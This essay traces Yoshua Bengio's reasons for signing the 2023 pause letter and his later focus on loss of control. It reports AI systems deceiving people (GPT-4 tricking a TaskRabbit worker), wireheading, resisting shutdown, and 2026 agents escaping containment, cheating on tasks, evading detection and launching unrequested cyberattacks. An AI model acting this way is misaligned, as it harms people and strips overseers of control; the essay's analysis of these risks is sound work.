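# Yoshua Bengio's reasons for signing the 2023 AI pause letter

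## The pause letter and the dangers it named

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and the founder of the AI research institute Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on examples. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that deep learning was behind two decades of steady and often surprising gains in what AI systems can do.

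In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write and converse) from OpenAI, a San Francisco company. At first Bengio said he had signed mainly because of what people might do with such systems and the threat to democracy. From May 2023 he increasingly stressed another danger, that people might lose control of AI altogether, and by 2026 this had become his main theme. How far this was a change of mind depends partly on what the letter said.

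Bengio's name carried weight because he had helped invent the technology in question. Hinton, who still worked at Google that March, did not sign, as Meyer (2023) noted two months later in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The institute listed Bengio first among its prominent signatories, ahead of Elon Musk. In *Why They're Worried*, a survey of early signatories for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) attributed the letter's fame to the credibility that experts lent it. It was somewhat unclear in the first days which names were real. Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on the list and then vanished from it. But Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, confirmed that Bengio had signed knowingly, according to Patriquin (2023) in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt*.

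### What the institute asked for

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it became public on 29 March. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT only the previous November, and by January more than 100 million people were using it (Murray, 2023). The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits; the other signatories first learned of the text when the institute asked them to sign. So Bengio, unlike almost everyone else on the list, had a chance to shape the wording or at least to object to it. The institute did not say how much of it he influenced.

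The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) primarily asks all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly, it asks governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. The letter describes the pause as "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever larger models.

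The drafters wanted all the laboratories to stop together because they saw them as being in a race. A laboratory that stops alone loses its lead to its rivals, so even a worried laboratory keeps going. The institute believed that the companies themselves would like a pause, and that a joint public promise would ease the competitive pressure on each of them. The drafters also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argued that this point had come.

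Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day of the letter's release that its drafters had not defined "more powerful" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power. A pause could then apply to runs above some threshold. This makes the request much more workable, because such runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide.

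During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them, so that any system built to those protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers were to turn to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. Meanwhile developers and policymakers were to hurry along a long list of measures:

- new public authorities for AI, with the job of tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
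- watermarks and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

Nobody could do all that in six months, and the institute admitted it. The letter also lacks a clear statement of what would have to be true for the pause to end. "At least" six months sets only a minimum. Elsewhere the drafters wrote that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. That condition is much harder to meet than waiting six months, and the drafters didn't specify whose confidence would count.

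### Four questions and several kinds of danger

The letter bases its case for a pause on four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with "propaganda and untruth"? Should we automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should we build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber us, become smarter than us, and replace us? Should we risk "loss of control of our civilization"? The letter then says that such decisions must not be left to unelected technology leaders.

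Writers on AI have separate names for these dangers. *Misuse* means doing harm with an AI system, on purpose or through carelessness. The institute's example is a model for designing medicines, which researchers showed in 2022 could also design new biochemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, has a narrower category, "malicious use", which covers only deliberate harm.

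*Concentration of power* means that a few people, companies or states come to hold control over AI and the power it brings. This can happen without any crime or malfunction. Training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if the trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027, which few organisations can afford. If three companies ended up with the only systems good enough to run banks, ministries and newsrooms, their owners could legally dictate terms to everyone else.

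*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts on goals its makers did not intend, in ways people cannot stop or correct. The 2025 report treats such scenarios as hypothetical and classes them as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. The problem arises because developers train a model towards a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. For instance, they may reward it for predicting the next word in a text when they want accurate and helpful answers. This gap produces errors in a chatbot, but it could have worse results in a system that can act on its own. A program told to raise a firm's profits, for example, might copy itself onto outside computers because it could not raise profits if someone switched it off.

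The line between misuse and loss of control is less clear than these definitions make it look. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 describes how the model, after prompting, tricked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The institute listed this beside the weapons example, as a harm that people could cause with existing models. It could equally count as an early case of a system deceiving a person to reach a goal.

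Two more terms describe the size of the harm, whatever its cause. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI system to design a virus that kills fifty million people. An *extinction risk* is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out, perhaps because AI systems beyond anyone's control have taken over the land and energy that people need to live. Someone can fear a catastrophe and still think extinction far-fetched. The pause letter mentions other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects on society" but does not use the word "extinction". That became the key word of a one-sentence statement that another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published on 30 May 2023. The statement did not call for a pause, and Meyer suspected that its lack of detail was what attracted people like Altman.

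None of the letter's four questions fits neatly under one of these headings. Propaganda is misuse when a government orders it, but a model can also spread untruths that nobody intended. Job losses follow from the ordinary, lawful use of systems that work, which is neither misuse nor loss of control. The 2026 safety report puts them in a third category, "systemic risks", according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Nonhuman minds might replace people by force, or slowly, as employers choose machines over workers. "Loss of control of our civilization" is broader than loss of control of a machine, and someone who feared only that a few companies would end up running everything could read the phrase as describing that fear.

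The footnotes are just as mixed. The drafters cited twelve works to support the opening claim that AI can pose profound risks. One is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of the language models of the time (its co-authors were among the letter's critics). Another is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people. A third estimates the effect of language models on the labour market.

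Anyone who answered "no" to even one of the four questions therefore had a reason to sign, and the request was the same whichever question it was. Bengio could have signed because he feared propaganda, even if he thought machine takeover was fiction, or the other way round. His signature shows only that he thought the pace was too fast and wanted the public to hear that. The institute conceded on 31 March that not all its signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", and it saw no harm in that.

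### The Turing test

In his April 2023 blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio used the term "Turing test", which the letter's drafters had not used. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. In its standard form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. In a simpler version, the judge talks to only one partner, which may be a person or a machine.

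Bengio wrote that systems of this class could already pass the Turing test, a claim that went slightly beyond the evidence available in spring 2023. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen tested the model in a public online game. With its best instructions, it was judged human 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Their *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a controlled trial in which each judge talked to a single partner. GPT-4 was judged human 54 per cent of the time, and people 67 per cent. Whether either result counts as passing the test depends on whether the standard is chance or the rate for real people.

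Models passed the standard version of the test later. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to converse with a person and a model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, a successor model, to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Without that persona, the figure dropped to 36 per cent. The studies in which models clearly passed also used English and participants in the United States, a limit that prompted the Finnish trial in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). Bengio's description was therefore premature as a general claim, but he was right about where the technology was heading.

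Passing the Turing test shows that a machine can imitate a person well enough to deceive, which bears most directly on misuse such as disinformation, fraud and impersonation. Jones and Bergen add that such machines could take over people's jobs. None of this requires the machine to have goals of its own. The same milestone can also support a different fear, that people will lose control of machines. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that Bengio was on record as saying AI had passed the test. Tegmark then went straight on to Turing's 1951 prediction that once machines outsmart people, people should expect to lose control to them.

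### What followed

Counts of the letter's signatures differ. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March 2023, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 two days later. The Future of Life Institute showed 27,565 on 5 May. Struckman and Kupiec, also writing in spring 2023, put the number above 50,000. The institute's later totals were much lower, at more than 30,000 in September 2023, according to its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), and 31,810 on its website in August 2026. The institute's count is safer to use because the higher figure may include names that nobody had yet checked.

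No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. But he was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter, and he also complained that the text lacked technical nuance. Google DeepMind was developing its Gemini model during the proposed six-month pause, according to The Decoder (2023). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Tegmark said that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss one.

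Governments did more than the laboratories. In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own one-year review, Aguirre (2024) listed a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. He did not claim that the letter had caused them. He wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that the most powerful systems remained "largely ungoverned".

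## What Bengio said when he signed

Bengio gave his reasons in an April 2023 blog post, which consists of a short statement and his answers to eight questions about the letter. He wrote that he had signed to alert the public that AI development was speeding up at the expense of caution and ethics. The speed had surprised him, and he would probably not have signed a year earlier.

The post is better evidence of Bengio's thinking than the letter is. The Future of Life Institute said it had consulted him, among others, on the text, but he described a smaller role in an interview with Smith (2023) for the podcast *Eye on AI*, released on 13 April. He said he was sent the letter and asked to sign it, proposed a change that the drafters did not make, and signed anyway. He didn't say what the change was.

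### The case for slowing down

The first reason Bengio gives in the post is deception. He wrote that machines can now converse with us and pretend to be human, and that people can misuse this power for political ends, at the expense of democracy. He did not explain how, but governments and parties have long been able to pay people to argue under false names. With a program that passes for human, one office could hold a million such conversations at once and tailor each one to the person on the other end.

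His next reason was that powerful tools concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He thought this endangered democracy, which he defined as power to the people, the opposite of concentrated power. He thought it also threatened markets, which need competition, and a global security balance that was already fragile. He had long worried about concentrated power, and had called for the breakup of Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft in 2017, according to *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry* (Patriquin, 2023). Shortly before the pause letter came out, he told the researcher Kate Crawford that large neural networks take huge amounts of capital and that he hoped society would own them. He said governments might create "a CERN of AI", a reference to the European physics laboratory (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford discuss the urgent need to regulate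 AI*).

Bengio also argued in the post that commercial competition had grown so intense since ChatGPT's release that companies might abandon the transparency and open science they had built up over a decade. He said the competition also rewarded the least careful companies. He suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for regulation that would bind everyone equally.

Google's behaviour fits Bengio's account, though one case can't show that competition generally makes companies less cautious. Patriquin recounted that Google declined to release a chatbot two of its researchers had built around 2021, because the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Then Microsoft put ChatGPT's technology into its Bing search engine, Google lost about $100 billion in market value, and in April 2023 Google's chief executive said that AI features were coming to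 its own search engine.

His last main reason was that legislatures take time to pass laws and regulators take time to apply them, so he wanted governments to move faster and developers to slow down. Bengio pointed out that society heavily regulates chemicals, aircraft, drugs and cars, and he thought computers deserved similar treatment. He cited the control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War as proof that countries can reach international agreements of this kind.

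Bengio also wanted public money for AI systems aimed at health research or climate change. He considered these systems much less open to misuse than general-purpose ones like GPT-4, and he called himself fundamentally optimistic about technology.

### What he said about autonomous systems

Early in the post, Bengio raised the risk of losing control of AI. He wrote that nobody could guarantee that dangerous autonomous systems, whose behaviour departs from human goals and values, would not arrive in the foreseeable future. He called AI that does harm despite its programmers' objectives a longer-term risk that was harder to predict than political manipulation. He thought researchers should study both.

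But when he answered the charge that the letter was alarmist, he set this danger aside. The letter did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, he wrote, and such a claim would be "technically wrong". That denial covers only GPT-4 and leaves open what later systems might do. He emphasized instead what he called both very dangerous and likely: what people could do with "these tools and their descendants" in the coming years, either out of malice or because they did not understand the consequences.

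Asked whether fears about AI were science fiction, Bengio pointed to harms that researchers had already documented, such as discrimination and bias, and to military drones that can kill. He did not defend the idea of machines escaping human control, which is what most people mock when they call such fears science fiction.

In spring 2023, Bengio was worried that people could use AI to cause catastrophic harm. At the launch of a Mila and UNESCO book on AI governance, he said the technology could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs". *AI potentially ‘as destructive as nuclear bombs,’ Mila founder says* (Patriquin, 2023) connected this remark with rapid commercialisation and the small number of developers. In April he told Patriquin by email that political takeovers by radical groups, wars and genocides had all started in the past with much less technological help.

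### Co-signers, longtermism and how to weigh risks

One of the eight questions was why Bengio had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed. He replied that the letter was about one subject and that signing it did not commit him to anything else the signatories had said. He named nobody, though Elon Musk was the most famous of the other signatories.

He then brought up *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. He said he disagreed with much of what its supporters had written about existential risks. He cared about long-term risks, which was why he campaigned on the climate, but the further off a risk is, the less certain it is. Harm to people alive today is more tangible, and he did not want anyone to put it aside. He wanted to weigh every risk, near or distant, by the size of its impact and its estimated probability.

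In its simplest form, this is a calculation of expected harm, which multiplies how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is and compares the results. The calculation gives distant or strange dangers no special status, but it doesn't by itself rank disinformation above machine takeover. If someone thinks there is one chance in a thousand that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives, as many as in a very large war that is certain to happen. A longtermist would add the generations who would never be born and get a far bigger number, but the present population is enough to put the danger near the top of the list.

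To rank takeover below political misuse, then, Bengio had to think takeover very improbable or have some other reason to discount it. He cited uncertainty, which is a weaker reason than it looks, because not knowing the odds of a disaster doesn't make them low. Someone who finds odds of one in ten and one in a million equally plausible should act as if the chance were about one in twenty. Bengio gave no figures, so nobody can check his calculation. His ranking depended on a judgement about likelihood and timing, and if that judgement changed, the same rule would produce a different order.

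### What a pause on training could achieve

If existing AI systems can already pass for human, a ban on training stronger ones doesn't fully address Bengio's leading reason for signing, because people could still use the existing ones to deceive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, raised a more general form of this objection on the day the letter came out. He told Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, that he liked the idea of a pause but wanted it to cover systems already in use and to come with a plan for what would follow. He saw neither in the letter. The objection applies especially to Bengio, who told Smith that he had signed when he did, and not a year earlier, because AI had reached the threshold where we can't be sure whether we are talking to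 a machine.

His text supports a two-part reply. First, the word "descendants" indicates that Bengio was worried about both GPT-4 and its successors, which might be cheaper, more persuasive and harder to detect. A pause would at least stop that part of the problem from growing. The Turing-test trials of 2025 suggest that later models were better at passing for human, so there was still something for a pause to prevent.

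A pause would also give legislators time to catch up, and the rules they write could apply to GPT-4 as well as to its successors. Bengio described two such rules to Smith. One would require watermarks. The model's word choices would follow a pattern that readers wouldn't notice but that a program from the company could recognise with, by his estimate, 99.999 per cent certainty. The other would require anyone who displays a text or image to say whether a person or a machine made it.

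This answers the objection only in part. Governments can require watermarks and labels without a pause in training. The pause helps if new models would otherwise arrive faster than anyone can write rules for them, which is a claim about the speed of law more than about deception. Bengio expected Canada to pass an AI law probably that spring and Europe to follow within the year, but at the press conference for the letter he conceded, as the institute did, that six months would not be enough. He called it "just the beginning", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), and said more ambitious and better thought-out proposals would have to follow.

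In the post, he defended the short pause by comparing it to climate policy, where every step in the right direction reduces future damage. The comparison is only partly convincing. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept in the ground reduces the damage, but laboratories that stop for six months could use the time to buy chips and prepare data, then train their next models faster, which would undo much of the delay.

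A pause fits his argument about competition much better, because stopping together would not put careful companies at a disadvantage. It would do less to address concentrated power. Smaller companies could have used the six months to train models up to GPT-4's level, which might have reduced OpenAI's lead, but the same few organisations would still have been the only ones able to afford to train more powerful models.

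All this depends on the laboratories complying, which Bengio barely expected. In the post he called the hope "slim" but said that it was worth starting a discussion that included all of society. Smith objected that the letter's headline called for a pause without mentioning faster regulation, and that his own brother had read only the headline. Bengio told him not to go by the headline, but also said plainly that he agreed with the pause. When Smith mentioned a complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing more powerful models, Bengio answered that a pause should not apply only to OpenAI or only to the United States. He said that a few companies might coordinate at first, but that governments would eventually have to make every company comply, and countries would need treaties.

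Bengio also thought China and democracies might reach an agreement, "even though it comes from different angles". He said China's leaders feared what these systems could do to public opinion because they did not want to lose power, while democracies wanted to protect open debate. This is an early example of Bengio accepting that others, including governments he did not admire, can support the same policy for different and even opposed reasons.

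If the letter's main use was to attract attention, it matters what people paid attention to. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Hendrix quoted, thought that the letter fed hype about AI, made existing harms harder to tackle and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. The linguist Emily Bender was glad to see the question about propaganda and untruth but dismissed the ones after it as "unhinged AI hype". The question she welcomed is close to the first reason Bengio gave for signing. Her criticism applied less to his own case than to the letter, though his signature lent weight to the whole text. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023) reports that by late May he thought the letter had succeeded in reaching the public and governments.

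### The same reasons in his interviews

Bengio mostly put the same reasons first in his other statements that spring. At the press conference on 29 March, he said he was concerned that powerful tools "can also have negative uses" and that society was not ready for them. To Smith, he stressed misuse, the haste that competition brings, and democracy. In early May, in an article that Fortune (2023) carried, he told the Associated Press that his "main concern" was the use of these systems to destabilise democracies, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. He had not mentioned cyberattacks in the post.

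The order in which Bengio gave his reasons varied somewhat with his audience. In his conversation with Crawford, who was herself attacking the industry's concentration, he focused on ownership and on a "race to the bottom" in carefulness and ethics, and said that it was "all about democracy". This variation is a reason for some caution, because he was speaking publicly to persuade people and may have led with the danger each audience would find easiest to believe. But his statements in a blog post, a press conference, a podcast and a news agency interview agree closely, and none of them suggests that he was holding back a greater fear.

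By May, though, Bengio was giving more attention to loss of control. In the same Associated Press interview, he said he was "pretty much aligned" with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and was warning that machines smarter than people could threaten humanity's survival. Bengio said they differed mainly in temperament, with Hinton the pessimist and himself more of an optimist, and he called both the short-term and the long-term dangers very serious. According to the notes for CBC's *AI 'godfather' on the tech's global threat* (2023), he appeared on a Canadian radio programme on 8 May to discuss near-term dangers and what it would take for AI to threaten humanity.

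Speaking to the *Financial Times* ten days later, he still warned of danger to democracy and to "the very nature of truth" (Bove, 2023, *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech’s arms race threatens*). But he also said that people risked losing control of more advanced AI within the decade. In April he had called this a longer-term risk that was hard to predict, without giving a date.

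## How his stated reasons changed from May 2023 to 2026

In his blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published later in May 2023, Bengio explained at length how people might lose control of AI. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He wrote that no such system existed yet, but argued from two hypotheses that people would be able to build one.

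### The argument for rogue AI

His first hypothesis is that machines can be as intelligent as people, because the human brain is a biological machine. Anyone who rejects this must think that intelligence needs something supernatural, or that it depends on the brain's material and not just on its computations. His second hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people because of its hardware. It could copy itself onto many computers, pool what the copies learned, and read the whole internet.

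His first claim, which follows fairly directly if both hypotheses hold, is that people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than people in all areas) that acts on its own to reach its goals. Researchers already train goal-directed programs by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for actions that bring it closer to a target. His second claim is that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would not harm humanity. For example, an AI asked to fix climate change but not told clearly what counts as harm might design a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle. His third claim is that someone could build a rogue AI as soon as researchers know how to build superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee safe goals.

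All three claims are about what could happen. Bengio accepted that the harm might not happen, but replied that a small error in an AI's goals would matter more as the gap in power between machines and people grew. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely the disaster is. The second claim is close to true by definition, since any very powerful system without a guarantee "could" do terrible harm. Much therefore depends on how someone would come to build such a machine.

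Bengio wrote that the simplest scenario is someone creating a rogue AI on purpose. Once the method is public, one or a few "genocidal humans" could build one and tell it to destroy humanity. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise to build and destroys one city or region, whereas software is cheap to copy. He had little confidence in built-in safeguards because users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

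This scenario extends his main worry in April, misuse, to a much more capable system and a much worse user. It also involves loss of control, because the machine then acts by itself and even its builder might be unable to stop it.

The other routes to rogue AI do not require anyone to intend harm. An AI may form subgoals that its makers never intended. For example, a military system ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might treat the enemy's population as an obstacle. Bengio expected armies and companies to give their systems more autonomy despite this risk, because it would help them win wars and market share. He had complained about the commercial race in April, and he now treated it as a possible cause of rogue AI.

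An AI might also learn to cheat on its rewards. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which an animal keeps pressing a lever to get pleasure from a wire in its brain until it starves. An AI that found a way to give itself the maximum reward might do anything to keep receiving it, whatever rules its makers had set. Bengio compared this to a corporation. Society wants useful goods from it but tells it to maximise profit within the law, and the corporation can then lobby to change the law.

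As a first step, Bengio proposed banning AI systems that are more capable than GPT-4 and have autonomy and agency. The pause letter had covered all systems more powerful than GPT-4, but only temporarily. He rejected a more drastic remedy, a world government that monitors every citizen, because it would mostly protect its own power.

### Whether good AI could stop bad AI

In June 2023, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answered 22 objections from an imagined sceptic. Several were roughly that if criminals and rogue machines have powerful AI, everyone else will too. On this view, safe systems would presumably outnumber dangerous ones and could detect new pathogens or defend computer networks.

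Bengio partly agreed. He wanted far more research on defensive AI, but he thought defenders would probably first need AI they could trust, which nobody could yet guarantee. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which one group finds a better algorithm, scales it up and has a system far ahead of all others. Everyone else would then have no comparable system to defend themselves with.

His reply is strong if progress comes in jumps but much weaker if many groups advance in small steps. He admitted that society would have a chance to adapt to slow growth. His proposal to restrict access to the most powerful systems would also leave fewer defenders, a drawback he accepted for systems that nobody had shown to be safe.

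He also gave readers a formula for making their own estimate. It needs four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal
- C: if A is true, someone's instructions will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will still prevent a catastrophe.

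The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If a reader puts A at 50 per cent, B and C at 10 per cent each, and D at 90 per cent, the risk is just under 1 per cent. If she trusts defences less and puts D at 50 per cent, it rises to almost 5 per cent. If she keeps D at 90 per cent but thinks C is impossible, the risk is still half a per cent, from deliberate misuse alone.

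Bengio's view of uncertainty also changed. In April he gave distant risks less weight because they are less certain. In June his imagined sceptic made a similar point about extinction, and Bengio replied that "unlikely" and "uncertain" are different things. If a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, he wrote, people should investigate it rather than dismiss it. That argument fixes the main weakness in his April reasoning. He still wanted to weigh risks by their uncertainty, but he now put much more emphasis on the size of the possible harm.

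### Extinction and democracy in 2023

Between those two posts, Bengio signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the other signatories. The sentence puts "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war without specifying a cause. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as easily as someone who feared a machine takeover. His signature is therefore good evidence that he now took the largest harms seriously, but little can be inferred from it about how he thought they would happen.

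Bengio was more specific in his Senate testimony of 25 July, where he said the catastrophic risks ranged from "major threats to democracy and national security" to losing control of humanity's future. His list of scenarios began with deliberate harm, such as disinformation or the design of weapons, followed by accidental harm from a tool, such as biased loan decisions. Loss of control came third, though he said it could emerge within a few years.

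He may have ordered this list from present dangers to future ones rather than by importance. He also told the senators that no advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. He called the idea that an AI might resist anyone who tried to switch it off "sound and real computer science". He had not defended that idea in April, when he answered the charge of science fiction.

In September, Bengio (2023) wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, that the pause letter was an attempt to gain time to study the risks to "democracy and humanity". He argued that democracy is worth protecting for its own sake and also makes catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian governments lack checks on their mistakes and care most about keeping power. He used "rogue AI" to mean a powerful AI with harmful goals, whether or not a person intended the harm, so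 the term now covered the worst cases of misuse as well as loss of control.

He also saw that his remedies could conflict. If governments license only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, they make it harder for a terrorist to get one, but they also give those laboratories enormous power. He proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded, so that if one went wrong the others would have similarly powerful AI. The plan depends on governments paying for very powerful technology without trying to control it, which he recognised as a difficulty.

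He continued to argue that people need not choose between addressing present harms and future ones. In the FAQ, he compared this to climate change, where today's droughts are no reason to ignore future sea level rise. The journalist Garrison Lovely later reported that Bengio called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

### His own accounts of the change

Bengio gave his fullest account of the change in an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Before ChatGPT, he wrote, he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of superhuman AI. He had followed the argument but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career.

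When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more and more impressed. He thought the main thing neural networks lacked was deliberate reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a method that might provide it, so he concluded that the remaining gap could close soon. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

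His figures vary a little between documents, but he consistently described a large shift. In the FAQ he gave his earlier range as 20 to 100 years and attached 95 per cent confidence to the new range, this time for superhuman intelligence. A shorter timeline could by itself have moved loss of control up his list of risks, under the same rule for weighing them that he had set out in April. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because he seems to have revised his timeline during the winter and spring, and in April he still put misuse first.

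The August post suggests that Bengio's concerns also widened from misuse to loss of control. He linked his decision to sign to the knowledge that language models had absorbed about people and society. Bad actors could exploit it, he wrote, with catastrophic results for democracy, public safety and national security. He then described reading more about AI safety and concluding that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

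That order agrees with what he said in April, but he gave no exact dates for the steps. Between those steps he mentioned Auto-GPT, a program that lets a chatbot act on the internet as an agent, and he listed loss of control among the possible catastrophes. Auto-GPT became widely known only after the pause letter came out, so it probably didn't influence his decision to sign. By August he may have been mixing what he thought in March with what he learned in the following weeks.

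He told the story differently in October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI company employees written for the news site Transformer. He wrote that when ChatGPT came out, he realised the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems "that we still don't know how to control". He then decided to devote his life to reducing the risks of AI. He attributed his earlier calm to motivated reasoning, which let him keep doing the work he loved. He did not mention misuse as a reason for the change.

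The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in 2026 he was explaining why he had changed the direction of his career, not why he signed a particular letter in March 2023. But in the later account, he describes several months of gradual change as a single moment. His other recollections fall between the two. In Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, he dated the start of the change to around January 2023, when it dawned on him that ChatGPT was mastering language. He told Fortune (2026) that the danger "exploded in my face" when he thought about whether his children would have a future.

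What Bengio said within weeks of the letter is better evidence of his reasons for signing than anything he wrote later. People tend to remember their past beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who now thinks control is the central problem can easily remember an earlier alarm as being about control, even if it was mostly about propaganda. Bengio also wanted engineers to resign in 2026, and the story of a scientist who stopped fooling himself suits that purpose. This doesn't mean he was dishonest. In his August 2023 post, he warned that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

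### LawZero and the warnings of 2026

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. The idea goes back at least to May 2023, when he wrote that the safest AI he could imagine would have a scientific understanding of the world but no agency. It would answer questions and have no goals of its own. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed using these "Scientist AIs" to advance knowledge and to monitor AI agents.

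In the June 2023 FAQ, he had acknowledged that anyone could turn the harmless system into an agent by writing a program that queries it for what to do next and then does it. So even complete technical success at LawZero would leave a need for laws and treaties. But in January 2026 he told Fortune he was increasingly confident that researchers could find a technical solution in a reasonable number of years.

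That September, Canada and Germany gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio's organisation now depends on other people believing that controlling AI is a serious problem. That is a reason to check his claims, but it can't explain why he changed his mind, because he did so two years before he founded LawZero.

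By 2026 Bengio could also point to actual events. Early that year, he told Transformer (*The ball is in policymakers' hands*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until then. In September, in his *Time* essay *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), he called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". In these incidents, AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

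Two days after the *Time* essay, he offered an explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Much of it repeats his May 2023 argument. Developers reward models for results, so the models behave as if they were pursuing goals, and staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal. He added that models first learn by imitating human writing, in which people constantly try to survive and get their way. He presented these explanations as hypotheses.

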